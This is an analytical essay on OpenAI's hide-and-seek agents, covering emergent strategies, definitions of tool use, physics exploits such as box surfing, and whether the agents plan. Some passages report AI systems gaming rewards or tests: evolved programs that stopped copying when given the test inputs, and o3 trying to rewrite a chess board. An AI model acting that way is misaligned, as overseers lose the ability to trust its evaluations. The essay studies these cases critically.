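No hide-and-seek agent needs to have compared an old way of playing with a new one and decided to switch. The move from ramp use to ramp defence took about 10 million episodes, during which PPO's updates between batches of games gradually made locking ramps more likely. A hider from episode 100 million and one from episode 110 million behave differently because they have different weights.

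In ramp defence, hiders lock the ramps during the preparation phase, before the seekers have moved, so nothing the seekers have done in that game can have prompted it. The hiders might be predicting an attack, but that would be planning, and it needs its own evidence. Otherwise, they are responding to how seekers behaved in earlier games, which changed the hiders' weights. By contrast, one of the note-keeping agents in *AgentGarten*, a seeker whose jump fell short, moved the ramp closer and tried again.

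The sequence as a whole can still be described as a series of responses. Ramps are of little use to seekers until there are forts to enter, and locking ramps gains the hiders little until seekers use them. The order of the stages is therefore largely built into the game, which helps explain why it recurs in the rebuilds. Joel Leibo, a DeepMind researcher, and three colleagues described innovation similarly in a manifesto that *Quanta* quotes. They wrote that it happens when a disturbance pushes part of a system into conditions where its old solutions no longer work. On this description, the innovation comes from the system of competing learners.

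The published game is also partly a product of selection by designers who knew what sort of play they hoped to see. They chose to include ramps and lockable boxes, and according to *Quanta*, the first four stages didn't surprise them. *AI Finds A Way* says they wanted strategies a human player might try, not exploits of the physics engine, and presents the project as an example of how designers often have to revise an environment repeatedly.

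But the researchers didn't dictate the behaviour. In a further variant, seekers earned reward by collecting food and hiders by protecting it, and the researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes, which Baker and colleagues call "completely surprising". Their rules did affect how soon this behaviour appeared. Penalising hiders for going too close to the outer walls after the preparation phase doubled the training needed, and applying the penalty throughout the episode doubled it again.

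Some of the seekers' behaviour could still turn out to be strategic in the everyday sense. A seeker, unlike a hider in the preparation phase, can see what the other side has done before it acts. If a seeker from the box-surfing stage used an unlocked ramp when it found one next to the fort, and surfed only when the ramps were locked far away, it would at least be adapting to its opponent within a single game. Researchers could test this with cross-play, by pairing such seekers with hiders from before ramp defence. Baker and colleagues had policies from all six stages, which they used in their transfer tests, but they report no matches between policies from different stages.

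## Tool use: which definitions the agents meet

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues call tool use "a hallmark of human and animal intelligence". They cite a report on crows that make hooks and the standard catalogue of tool use in animals, but they don't check whether their agents meet the catalogue's definition. A seeker that drags a ramp to a wall would meet it. A hider that blocks a doorway is doing something closer to nest building, and a hider that locks a ramp in a far corner isn't using the ramp.

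### Three definitions

Benjamin Beck's book *Animal Tool Behavior* (1980) supplied the definition that most researchers on animal cognition used for the next thirty years. According to Beck, an animal uses a tool when four things are true:

- It employs an object outside its body that isn't attached to anything.
- With this object it changes "the form, position, or condition" of another object, another animal or itself, more efficiently than it otherwise could.
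- It holds or carries the object during use or just before.
- It is responsible for the object's "proper and effective orientation".

Beck wasn't satisfied with this. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use* quotes him as admitting that after fifteen years of trying he had "not been totally successful".

The word "condition" is one weak point. St. Amant and Horton point out in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use* (2007) that a chimpanzee that puts on a researcher's lost hat has changed its own condition to "having a hat on its head", and a bird that adds a twig to its nest has changed the nest's stability. Few people would call either one tool use. The definition they published in *Animal Behaviour* in 2008 requires control over a freely manipulable object with one of two goals. One is to alter a target through "a dynamic mechanical interaction", as when an ape cracks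 a nut with a stone. The other is to mediate "the flow of information" between the user and its surroundings or other organisms, as when a gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick.

This definition also has vague terms. St. Amant asked on the Oxford University Press blog whether wasps have goals, and one could ask the same about the seekers. Treating the effect that training rewarded as the goal is enough to classify the agents' behaviour, and it leaves open whether the agents represent that goal.

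Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck revised the 1980 definition in 2011. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* describes their book's influence on the field as unrivalled. The new definition includes attached objects that the animal can manipulate, such as a branch still on its tree. It also requires the user to hold and directly manipulate the tool, but this can happen at any time before use.

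### Sorting the agents' behaviour

The seeker's use of a ramp clearly meets the 1980 and 2011 definitions. The ramp is a loose object, the seeker holds it while dragging it and has to turn it correctly, and the ramp then changes the seeker's position from outside the fort to inside. A seeker that climbs a ramp already standing beside the fort is not using a tool, because it never held the ramp. The rise in ramp movement that Baker and colleagues measured is therefore better evidence of tool use than a count of successful break-ins would be.

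St. Amant and Horton's definition probably excludes the ramp. In their survey *Robot tool use*, Qin, Brawer and Scassellati (2023) interpret it as excluding an ape that stacks boxes to reach bananas, because the boxes stay fixed once stacked. A ramp standing against a wall is just as static, and the seeker climbs it as the ape climbs its boxes.

The box in the doorway is harder to classify. It changes the hiders' condition from exposed to hidden, but that satisfies Beck's wording only if "condition" is read so loosely that every nest would also count as a tool. A hider may also let go of the box long before the seekers can move, which fits the 2011 wording better than Beck's "just prior to use". Biologists usually treat nests and dams as construction, and a fort made of locked boxes belongs in the same category.

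The box might still count as a tool under St. Amant and Horton's clause about information, because it stops seekers from seeing the hiders, and the game's reward depends only on whether a seeker sees a hider. But their examples, such as testing water or brandishing a stick as a threat, involve gaining or sending information. They probably didn't intend "mediating" information to include blocking a view.

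Locking a ramp far away is neither tool use nor construction. The hider moves the ramp but doesn't use it to change anything else, so the ramp is a target. St. Amant and Horton give the example of a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on the ground and happens to flatten the earth. The nut is the target, and there is no tool. Even if the missing ramp alters the seekers' condition, the hider isn't using it as a tool, just as someone who hides a rival's hammer isn't using the hammer.

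Two less famous behaviours are better examples of tool use than forts. One is the moving shield from the runs without walls, which fits the definitions better because a hider holds it throughout. Michigan Public's *Myth Busting* (2011) mentions a close parallel from the 2011 catalogue, an octopus that carries a coconut shell around to hide in.

The other comes from the food-protection game. When the researchers penalised hiders throughout the episode for going near the outer walls, the hiders learned to hold a long box and use it to push the frozen seekers into a corner. The box moves another agent by direct contact while the hider steers it, which satisfies even St. Amant and Horton's mechanical clause.

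| Behaviour | 1980 and 2011 definitions | 2008 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker drags a ramp to a wall and climbs it | tool use | probably not |
| Hider locks a box in a doorway | construction, unless "condition" is read very broadly | construction, unless blocking the view counts |
| Hider locks a ramp far away | neither | neither |
| Hider carries a box as a shield | tool use | tool use if blocking the view counts |
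| Hider pushes a frozen seeker with a box | tool use | tool use |

When tool use began depends on whether fort building counts as tool use. Baker and colleagues count it, which puts the start at about 25 million episodes. If fort building is classed as construction instead, the first clear tool use in the main game is the seekers' use of ramps, at about 100 million episodes.

### What grabbing and locking leave out

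To get a bucket of food from the bottom of a tube, a New Caledonian crow has to find or make a hook, hold it in its bill at a workable angle, lower it into the tube, catch the bucket's handle and pull the bucket up without losing it. For robots, Qin and colleagues break such a task down into where to grip the tool, where the tool should touch its target, what path it should follow and how much force to apply. The robot must also adjust its model of its own body to account for the tool's added length.

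The hide-and-seek agents don't have to do most of this. An agent is a sphere without hands, and its grab is a single on/off signal, so it can't choose a bad grip. It still has to approach the right object, drag it to the right place and turn it to face the right way. It therefore meets Beck's condition about orientation, but only by steering.

Locking replaces even more skill. An ape that wanted to stop a rival from pushing a box out of a doorway would need a heavy box or a way to wedge it in place.

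The agents also get help in recognising tools. Their network uses one set of weights for all boxes and another for all ramps, so a seeker never has to work out from an object's shape that the object can be climbed. A crow, by contrast, has to pick out a usable twig from whatever is lying around.

The agents cannot make tools under these rules, because no action changes an object's shape. They learned to use and combine objects that the programmers had supplied, although Quanta Magazine reported that the players "taught themselves to make their own tools".

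The standard definitions barely capture these differences. Mangalam and Fragaszy (2016), in *Transforming the body-only system into the body-plus-tool system*, object that such definitions typically cover what an object does and what effect it has, but leave out the changing relation between body, task and environment. The crow and the seeker both use tools by Beck's criteria, although the game supplies most of the physical skill that makes tool use difficult for a crow.

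### Using a tool and understanding it

An animal can meet a definition of tool use without knowing why the tool works. Antlion larvae throw sand at their prey, which counts as tool use, and they do it in much the same way every time. The habit evolved from the random sand-flicking that antlions use to maintain their pits. Brooks and Yamamoto (2021), in *Response*, list several researchers, including Beck, who accept that tool use can occur without sophisticated cognition.

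Sources disagree about Beck's own view. Qin and colleagues say he excluded a rat pressing a lever for food because he wanted the user to understand how the tool relates to the goal. St. Amant and Horton say he excluded the rat because the lever is attached to its surroundings, and that he explicitly left cognitive processes out of consideration. The 1980 definition supports St. Amant and Horton, since it doesn't mention understanding. Qin and colleagues do require understanding in their own account of robot tool use, so by their standard it remains open whether the seeker uses a tool.

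Researchers who want to know whether an animal understands its tool have to change the problem. The best-known test is the trap tube. The experimenter puts food inside a clear horizontal tube, and the animal pushes it out with a stick. The tube has a hole partway along with a pocket beneath it, so pushing from one end gets the food out and pushing from the other drops it into the pocket. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave this task to four capuchin monkeys in the 1990s, and one learned to avoid the trap. They then turned the tube over so the trap was on top and harmless. The monkey kept avoiding it, which suggests it had learned which end to push from without understanding what the hole did.

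Francisco Silva and his colleagues later weakened that conclusion by finding that adult humans also avoid a harmless trap, presumably because avoiding it takes no extra effort. Continuing to take an unnecessary precaution is good evidence of poor understanding only if the precaution takes considerable effort.

Other tests offer a choice between a tool that works and one that can't, such as a rake with a floppy head, or they provide unfamiliar materials. By the age of four, children can choose a hooked pipe cleaner over a straight one to get an object out of a narrow tube. An animal that succeeds with new materials can't be relying only on the look of a tool it has used before.

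Baker and colleagues report no test of this kind. They did run trained agents, without further training, in games with up to six hiders, up to four ramps, or extra boxes, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually. This shows that the behaviour still works with more of the same objects, but each object worked as it had in training. One of the five transfer tasks gave ramps a new use, climbing between doorless rooms, but the agents received further training on it, and the ramps again worked normally.

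Such tests were possible in 2019. That year, *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, inspired by tool-use experiments with animals, studied how well reinforcement-learning agents generalise.

A fair version for hide-and-seek would have to change something the agents can observe. If the experimenters made the ramps too low to reach the top of a wall, hiders might still lock them because they couldn't tell a low ramp from a normal one, since agents receive size information only for boxes of random shape. The unreachable ramp described earlier would work better, because agents receive the positions of the ramps they can see. It would also avoid the weakness of the harmless trap, since a hider that spends part of its 96 preparation steps on a useless ramp has less time to build.

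Unfamiliar materials are harder still, because the network has no input for a new type of object. When Baker and colleagues added construction sites to one of the transfer tasks, they had to give the network a new layer with random weights to process the sites. To test an agent with a plank, researchers would have to label the plank as a box or a ramp in the network's input, or train the agent further first.

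### Evolution or problem solving?

This gap is relevant to a question Marc Toussaint raised with *Quanta*, which was whether such work imitates the way evolution fits agents to a niche or the way an animal solves an unfamiliar problem on the spot. Toussaint had worked with Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum on a system that reasons about what arbitrary objects can do mechanically, although it needs perfect knowledge of the physics.

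The published evidence fits the evolutionary description better. The weights change only between games, so within a game an agent can adapt only through its short-term memory and its responses to what it observes. The agents meet a fairly broad range of conditions, since the walls and starting positions keep changing, but the types of object and the task are always the same. Baker was right about the mechanism, though, when he told *Quanta* that "we aren't doing evolution in this environment".

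In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) describe the Virtual Tools game, which they built to study how people solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The player sees a two-dimensional scene and has to get a red object into a green area by picking one of three unfamiliar objects and placing it somewhere in the scene. The program then switches on the physics, and the player can only watch. If the attempt fails, the player resets the scene and tries again. The levels require different solutions, such as launching a ball, blocking its path or propping up a platform.

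The researchers recruited 94 people online and gave each of them 14 levels from a set of 20. People could move on from a level after two minutes. On average they solved 81 per cent of the levels and took 4.5 attempts per level. Success rates ranged from 31 per cent on the hardest level to 100 per cent on the easiest. The set included six pairs of levels that differed only in small details. In four of these pairs, people's first attempts differed between the two versions, so they were responding to the details before they had any feedback.

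To explain this speed, Allen and colleagues built a computer model that tries out placements in a rough internal simulation before acting. It starts with placements above or below movable objects, simulates each one four times with some randomness, and acts when a result looks good enough or after simulating too many options. It shifts its search towards whatever worked best in simulation or in the game. The model averaged 4.24 attempts per level, close to the human figure, and did worse when the researchers removed the simulation, the initial guesses or the updating. Its success rates also matched those of another 50 people on ten new levels without retuning.

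The hide-and-seek seekers needed about 100 million episodes before they used ramps. Comparing that figure directly with the number of attempts people needed in the Virtual Tools game would be misleading, because people came to the game with years of experience of falling and rolling objects, while the seekers had to learn everything, starting with how to move. An attempt in the Virtual Tools game is also a single placement, while an episode of hide-and-seek involves 240 rounds of small movements. Nobody has published the fair comparison, which would count how many attempts a fully trained seeker needs to solve a physical problem it has never seen.

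Allen and colleagues ran a similar test on a different learning agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action without simulating its results. They trained it on 4,500 randomly generated levels and let it keep learning on the 20 test levels, but it solved those at a rate barely above chance. So experience with similar puzzles doesn't guarantee flexible tool use. But 4,500 levels is little practice by OpenAI's standards, so we can't infer from this result how a hide-and-seek agent would do.

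In the World Economic Forum's *This is how humans have learned to used tools to solve problems*, Tenenbaum contrasted the "handful of trials" people need with the "millions or billions of experiences" reinforcement-learning systems needed at the time. Agents built on large pretrained models have since narrowed that gap. The players in *AgentGarten*, the October 2026 remake of hide-and-seek, ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. After the early shelters described above, seekers used a ramp to cross walls by the tenth round, within about fifty games.

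These agents learned by writing notes. The hider and the seeker each began with an empty "playbook", a folder of short notes with one lesson per file, some of which could contain code. After each round, both reviewed their own programs and the images they had seen, worked out what had gone wrong and added to their notes. In the next round, the agents received these notes and decided which applied to the new layout.

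This is much closer to solving a problem on the spot. The seeker that moved its ramp nearer after a failed jump behaved much as people do in the Virtual Tools game. But the model started with general knowledge, which is why Chi and colleagues warned against calculating a ratio of sample efficiency, and it may also have learned this particular solution in training. The 2019 experiment was widely reported, so the web text used to train the model probably described hiders building forts and seekers using ramps.

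The evidence is also thin. Chi and colleagues describe one recorded run and illustrate it with three games. They don't say how often the seekers' ramps worked or how agents without playbooks would have done. They tried the same procedure in four other worlds, with one episode per round, and the scores didn't always rise steadily. An agent driving a wheel loader in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100 in successive rounds. A stronger test of problem solving would use a physical puzzle that nobody has written about, or a hide-and-seek arena in which the well-known ramp trick fails. Chi and colleagues could build either by changing the code of their simulated worlds.

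## Box surfing and other physics exploits

The seekers' most surprising use of a tool, box surfing, depended on a shortcut in the simulation. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker and colleagues count it as a stage of strategy, but at the end they list it among the "unwanted behaviors" they would like future environments to prevent.

### How a seeker rides a box

Seekers can't move a ramp that the hiders have locked, but they can still climb it. Box surfing takes advantage of this:

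1. The seeker grabs an unlocked box and drags it next to a locked ramp.
2. It lets go of the box and climbs the ramp.
3. It jumps from the ramp onto the box, which is too high to climb from the floor.
4. It grabs the box underneath it and pushes itself towards the fort, and the box moves with it.
5. At the edge of the fort, it jumps inside.

The fourth step wouldn't work in the real world. A person standing on a crate can't drive it steadily across the floor by pushing on it, because every push on the crate produces an equal push back on the person. They would have to push against something else, such as the ground. The agents have no legs, so the designers let them move by applying a force directly to their own bodies. The program applies this force whether or not the agent is touching the floor, so a seeker on top of a box can still accelerate, and if it is holding the box, the box moves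 with it. The rules let agents grab only nearby objects in front of them, but these evidently include a box they are standing on.

Box surfing doesn't require any error in MuJoCo, the physics engine. In place of walking, the designers had agents move by a force applied directly to their bodies. This is unrealistic, but the agents had moved this way since their first game. When an agent holds the box it is standing on, the force should move the box too, just as it does when a seeker drags a box along the floor.

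Quanta Magazine points out that surfing combines mobility with height, so a seeker can look over walls as it moves. A seeker earns its reward just by seeing a hider, so it may not need to jump into a fort if it can see inside. Surfing also counts as tool use under Beck's definition, because the seeker holds the box while using it to change its own position.

Seekers had learned to drag objects and climb ramps by the third stage. To surf, they still had to learn to do both in the right order and then grab the box from above. As with ramp use, the early steps bring no reward by themselves, which probably helps explain why surfing appeared so late.

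### The other exploits

OpenAI presented box surfing together with three other "surprising behaviors", which the technology news site Packt Hub summarised.

In one exploit, hiders who faced no penalty for leaving the play area would "in rare cases" take a box and run away with it indefinitely. Baker and colleagues add that the hiders used the boxes as shields. A penalty for leaving the arena stopped this, so it occurred only in earlier versions of the game. *AI Finds A Way* says the hiders always won in those versions by running away, which seems to conflict with "rare cases". Perhaps hiders often ran away but rarely took a box with them.

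Hiders also learned to put ramps out of seekers' reach by pushing them through the arena's outside walls at certain angles, according to Benson in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*. OpenAI doesn't say which version of the game this happened in, but it may have been the simpler quadrant arena, where agents can't lock ramps. Agents there lose reward if they take an object outside, a penalty that Baker and colleagues don't mention for the main game. The researchers probably added it because they had seen ramps leave the quadrant arena or expected them to.

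Seekers also learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI also doesn't say which version of the game this happened in or how often. Of the four exploits, only box surfing is a named stage of the published game.

OpenAI attributes the vanishing ramps to "contact physics" but doesn't explain the error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Baker and colleagues cite, describes a similar case. It collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures by copying them with random changes and keeping the ones that score best. In one project, the simulator calculated motion in coarser time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have so few cells that their undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and these pushes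 made them vibrate quickly across the ground. A similar correction could push out a ramp jammed into a wall, or a seeker wedged between the two.

### Breaking physics and breaking rules

The press typically described these exploits as cheating or rule-breaking, as in Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* and the World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules*. The text of the latter, republished from TechCrunch, more soberly calls surfing the use of "an unintended feature of the game world". The Sociable wrote that the AI was "even breaking the simulated laws of physics". OpenAI had encouraged this language by tweeting, when it announced the work, that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics". Journalists had also called such behaviour cheating before. For example, MIT Technology Review's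 *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) covered a program that found a scoring bug in the arcade game Q*bert.

"Breaking physics" is an accurate description if it means that the simulation stopped resembling the real world. But the agents can't break the simulation's own laws, because whatever the program calculates is what happens in that world. Lehman and colleagues describe a team that used simulated evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with an energy model supplied by physicists. The best solution put all the atoms at the same point in space. When the annoyed physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, the team asked why the physicists' model hadn't caught that case.

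Cheating is a more serious charge, because it requires a player to break a rule and have some grasp that it is a rule. A chess player who moves a rook while her opponent is looking away is cheating because the rules forbid something that the board allows. The hide-and-seek agents never face a rule of that kind. The program makes it impossible for a seeker to unlock a hider's ramp. It lets agents leave the arena but deducts 10 points, a penalty they learn about in the same way as any other reward. Nothing in the agents' observations or reward indicated that the designers wanted boxes to stay put under a rider, so the seekers had no way of knowing that the designers had intended them to climb ramps but not to surf.

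A program can behave differently when it is being checked, as a cheat might, without understanding rules or having any concept of a test. Charles Ofria, one of Lehman's co-authors, was studying computer programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs, and programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. Some of these passed the test by chance and copied faster afterwards.

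"Cheating" describes some other AI systems better than it describes the hide-and-seek agents. The language model o3, for example, tried to rewrite the board in its chess games after training on text about the rules of chess.

"Exploit" is a better word for what the hide-and-seek agents did, because it implies only a gap between what the designers wanted and what they built. Lehman and colleagues distinguish two common sources of such gaps. The score can reward the wrong thing, as it did when hiders could win by running away forever, or the software can have a bug, as it presumably did when ramps went through walls. Box surfing fits neither case well, because the seekers were rewarded for finding hiders, as intended, and the program applied the movement force as the designers had written it.

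The designers' choices about what to fix therefore largely determined whether surfing counted as a strategy or an exploit. They added a penalty to stop hiders from running away but didn't change the movement force. If they had limited that force to agents touching the floor, surfing would have been impossible, and the paper might have reported four stages instead of six.

### What the researchers' surprise shows

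Baker told Benson that the team was "probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge". Several journalists took box surfing as a sign of the agents' ingenuity. *Quanta* called it a more innovative use of tools "than the human programmers had imagined", and Doyle (2019) used the word "genius" in *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way*. Benson suggested that because the agents could exploit flaws in the game, this type of AI might find solutions a human wouldn't consider. According to Engadget, Baker said such systems might one day solve problems "that humans don't yet know how to".

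Surprise depends on the observer as much as on the agent, which weakens this inference. Lehman and colleagues define it as seeing an outcome that differs significantly from one's expectations, and stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. The OpenAI researchers wrongly believed that ramp defence would be the last stage, which shows that they had overlooked a consequence of their own movement rule. A colleague who had asked beforehand what happens when an agent grabs the box it is standing on could have worked out from the code that surfing was possible, and the same behaviour would then have surprised her less.

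Other observers reacted differently. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, asked *Quanta* whether the hide-and-seek results should surprise anyone after what AI systems had already done in the video games Dota and StarCraft.

Measuring the agents' inventiveness by the researchers' surprise also gives odd results. The first four stages didn't surprise the team, so fort building would count as uninventive and surfing as inventive, although the same training method produced both and nobody had shown the agents either one. In the food-protection game, the hiders surprised the researchers with a trap, but also by not building the large fort the team had expected, which ought to count against their inventiveness if the trap counts for it.

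Even careful researchers can fail to foresee exploits like these. Lehman and colleagues warn against hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once it has happened. They also point out that the outcome of many programs can't be predicted without running them. Their collection shows that such surprises are not new, but not how often they occur, because its 32 anecdotes were chosen from 90 submissions as a sort of "greatest hits".

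Some of the anecdotes closely resemble the hide-and-seek exploits. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and selected them for jumping. Some knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air, much as the ramp and wall threw the seekers. During the development of the video game *NERO*, robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls. Random variation and selection produced both behaviours without any reasoning about physics engines, so similar exploits in hide-and-seek don't require an agent that understands the physics or sets out to find a loophole.

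A more mundane explanation is that the agents played for a very long time. By the time surfing appeared, they had played about 91 billion time steps, in arenas with different layouts and with some randomness in every action. If a quirk of the simulator helps one side, the agents will probably stumble on it eventually, and PPO will make the actions involved more likely, as it would for any other good move.

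### Whether finding the exploit was creative

The best reply is to judge what training produced, regardless of whether it was surprising. Lehman and colleagues use what they call the standard definition of creativity, which requires only that something be original and effective. They argue that it would be parochial to call a human creative for inventing something but deny that evolution is creative when it produces the same thing. Surfing meets this definition because it was new to the seekers, seems to have been new to their designers, and got seekers into forts that ramp defence had protected until then.

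This is a reasonable use of the word, and it has practical value. In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving control software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and got nearly perfect solutions suspiciously fast. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. The solutions were useless for stopping an aircraft, but they led to the idea of using evolution to find software bugs. A search that reliably finds what designers have missed is useful even without any understanding of what it finds.

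But a definition that requires only originality and effectiveness is easy to satisfy. Running away forever with a box also meets it, and few people would call that inventive.

It also leaves open who or what was creative. Lehman and colleagues attribute creativity to the evolutionary process, but say that it "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity". *Mind the gap*, a paper on how to study creativity, instead argues that calling a process creative is "less than meaningful" if there is no definable agent behind it, and that evolution may be better described as serendipitous.

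Hide-and-seek has a definable agent, but on either view that agent need not have invented box surfing. A seeker that surfs may be repeating what earlier training made likely, like a chess player using an opening that someone else worked out.

To find out whether a seeker ever invented surfing, researchers would need to examine the first few rides. If those seekers got onto a box and grabbed it by chance, training reinforced an accident. Luck would be a less convincing explanation if a seeker that had never surfed fetched a box, took it straight to a locked ramp and rode it to the fort. Baker and colleagues report when surfing became typical, but they don't describe the first rides.

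## Planning and foresight

The best argument that the hide-and-seek agents plan comes from how hiders deal with ramps. In the ramp-defence stage, hiders start dragging the ramps away to lock them before any seeker has moved or any agent has received a reward, and the first reward may still be 90 time steps away. Moving and locking the ramps helps the hiders only if a seeker would otherwise have fetched one later. A person who did this would almost certainly have thought about the seekers first.

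The order of the work also looks planned. In the games that Baker and colleagues trace step by step in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the hiders secure the ramps before they close the fort. If they closed the fort first, they would shut themselves in with the ramps still free outside.

### Two explanations for one precaution

A locked ramp could result from decision-time planning or from a learned response. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning in a way that suits networks without a built-in planner. Under this definition, a plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

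A learned response involves no such evaluation, but it can still depend on the situation. The policy's input includes the positions of the visible ramps and the time left in the preparation phase, and its memory carries information about what the agent has already done. Training could therefore teach a hider to fetch a loose ramp when plenty of time is left, and to go for the boxes when the ramps are out of the way. Together, these responses would put the work in the right order, even in a layout the hider had never encountered. Both explanations therefore predict that hiders will lock the ramps and then build a fort.

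The course of training slightly supports the view that the hiders' defenses were learned responses rather than the result of planning. Hiders could already drag and lock boxes when seekers began to use ramps, but they did not typically lock the ramps until about 10 million episodes later. They took another 70 to 80 million episodes to respond to box surfing by locking the spare boxes. An agent that could compare possible futures, and that had a good general model of what seekers can climb and move, should have needed less practice. But even hiders that planned might have been slow to respond if their model was incomplete and they first had to learn from experience that a box can carry a seeker.

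Part of the question is easier to answer in the recent remake *AgentGarten*, because its agents act by writing short programs. When a program sets out several moves in advance, anyone can read them, although the program doesn't show whether the agent compared them with alternatives. The 2019 agents choose their actions one time step at a time, so any plan they had would have to be somewhere in the network's activity.

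### How an action that earned nothing gets credit

Even if the hiders don't plan, training alone can teach them to do useful work long before it is rewarded, through the calculation that assigns credit to each action.

Baker and colleagues used generalized advantage estimation, a method published in 2015. It starts from *V*, the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. For each time step *t*, the program calculates a prediction error:

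*δ*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γV*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at that step, *s*ₜ is the situation before the action and *s*ₜ₊₁ the situation after it. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for slightly less. The error is positive if the step went better than the critic's estimate implied, either because a reward arrived or because the estimate itself went up. The advantage of an action is the error at its own step plus all the later errors, with weights that shrink as they get further away:

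*A*ₜ = *δ*ₜ + (*γλ*)*δ*ₜ₊₁ + (*γλ*)²*δ*ₜ₊₂ + …

In the hide-and-seek runs, *γ* was 0.998 and *λ* was 0.95. Each further step therefore multiplies the weight by 0.9481, halving it about every 13 steps.

Suppose a hider locks a ramp at step 20, 76 steps before the program releases the seekers. A prediction error at the moment of release has a weight of 0.9481⁷⁶, or about 0.017, in the advantage of locking. All the errors from the release onwards together carry less than 2 per cent of the total weight. If a seeker without a ramp fails to get into the fort at step 150, and this goes better for the hiders than the critic had estimated, the resulting prediction error has a weight of only about 0.001.

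Discounting alone would leave a reward 76 steps away with 86 per cent of its value, so the reduction doesn't mean that the agents were trained to ignore the distant future. Most of the reduction comes from *λ*, which controls how far the calculation relies on the critic instead of on what happened later in that game. Relying on the critic removes a lot of noise, because many other things happen in 76 steps, but any mistakes in the critic's estimates then affect the advantage.

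Credit for locking the ramp must therefore come mainly from a change in the critic's estimate when the ramp is locked. If, to use invented figures, the critic estimates a hider's future reward at 20 points while the ramp is free and 50 once it is locked, the prediction error is 0.998 × 50 − 20, or 29.9, even though the reward at that step is zero. This error counts at full weight toward the credit for locking, while an error of the same size when the seekers are released would add only about 0.5. The hider's actions in dragging the ramp also get some credit from the 29.9 because they came only a few steps earlier.

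The critic has to learn that a free ramp is bad for hiders, which it can do by working backwards through the game. It may first learn a low estimate for situations in which a seeker is standing on a ramp beside the fort. It then lowers its estimates for situations that tend to lead there, in which the seekers have been released and a ramp is free. After more batches of games, the change reaches the end of the preparation phase, and eventually step 20. By then, locking a ramp raises the estimate immediately, and PPO makes locking more likely. This process does not require a hider to represent a seeker's attack.

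The critic is probably even more important because of how the program divides its recordings. The program calculates advantages within the 160-step windows mentioned earlier, which are shorter than a 240-step episode. If these windows follow one another without gaps, as the paper's description suggests, every second episode is cut at step 80, 16 steps before the seekers can move. When a hider locks a ramp at step 20 of such an episode, the calculation for that action includes no reward from the hiding part of the game, so the critic's estimates are the only information about what might follow.

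During training, each weight update accounts for the effects of what the LSTM stored over only 10 time steps. A hider that formed a plan at step 5 and kept it until step 60 would get no direct training signal for keeping it that long. This makes long-lasting plans harder to learn but not impossible, because a network that has learned to preserve information over shorter periods can also keep it for more than 10 steps. An agent could also make a new plan at every step.

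### A critic with more information than the players

The critic isn't used during play, so its estimates can affect whether a hider locks a ramp only through the changes they made to the policy's weights during training.

Agents trained with a masked critic, which sees only what the agent it evaluates can see, got no further than ramp use on the same computing budget as agents trained with an omniscient critic. Baker and colleagues had planned to compare how long each version took to reach ramp defence, but had to compare the time to ramp use instead. They call the omniscient critic "critical" to the progression at the scale they used.

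They don't explain why, but the credit calculation suggests a reason. A hider locking one ramp may be facing away from the other ramp, its teammates and a half-finished fort. An omniscient critic receives all this information, so its estimate can rise as soon as the hider locks the last free ramp. A masked critic has only the hider's current view and its own memory, so its estimate will probably change less reliably at the step where most of the credit has to come from.

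Some of the apparent foresight therefore came from the critic, a network used during training that had information no player had. Even the critic needn't have foreseen an attack. It outputs a single number, and it can learn to output a low one when ramps are free without representing a seeker climbing over a wall.

The ablation compares two sources of information for the critic. Either kind of critic could in principle train a policy that plans, so the result doesn't show that the policy lacks plans of its own. The critic also evaluates the seekers' actions, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the hiders learned. The masked version reached its training time limit, and it might have progressed further with longer training.

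### Forts around food

A hider that had its own plans should be able to adapt them to a new goal. Baker and colleagues tried something like this in the first of the food experiments described earlier, which they ran to see whether a second source of reward would change where hiders build. They placed five food pellets in a central area a quarter as wide as the arena, and each pellet could earn the hiders one point per time step while they stayed hidden. In the game the researchers illustrate, the hiders lock the ramps at the boundary, build a fort around the food while the seekers are still frozen, and then eat inside it.

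The hiders could be building a fort around the food pellets to save them for later. But a learned response could produce the same behaviour, because the hiders' policy had been fully trained with food in the game. Building a fort around the pellets had earned more reward than building one elsewhere, so training favoured it.

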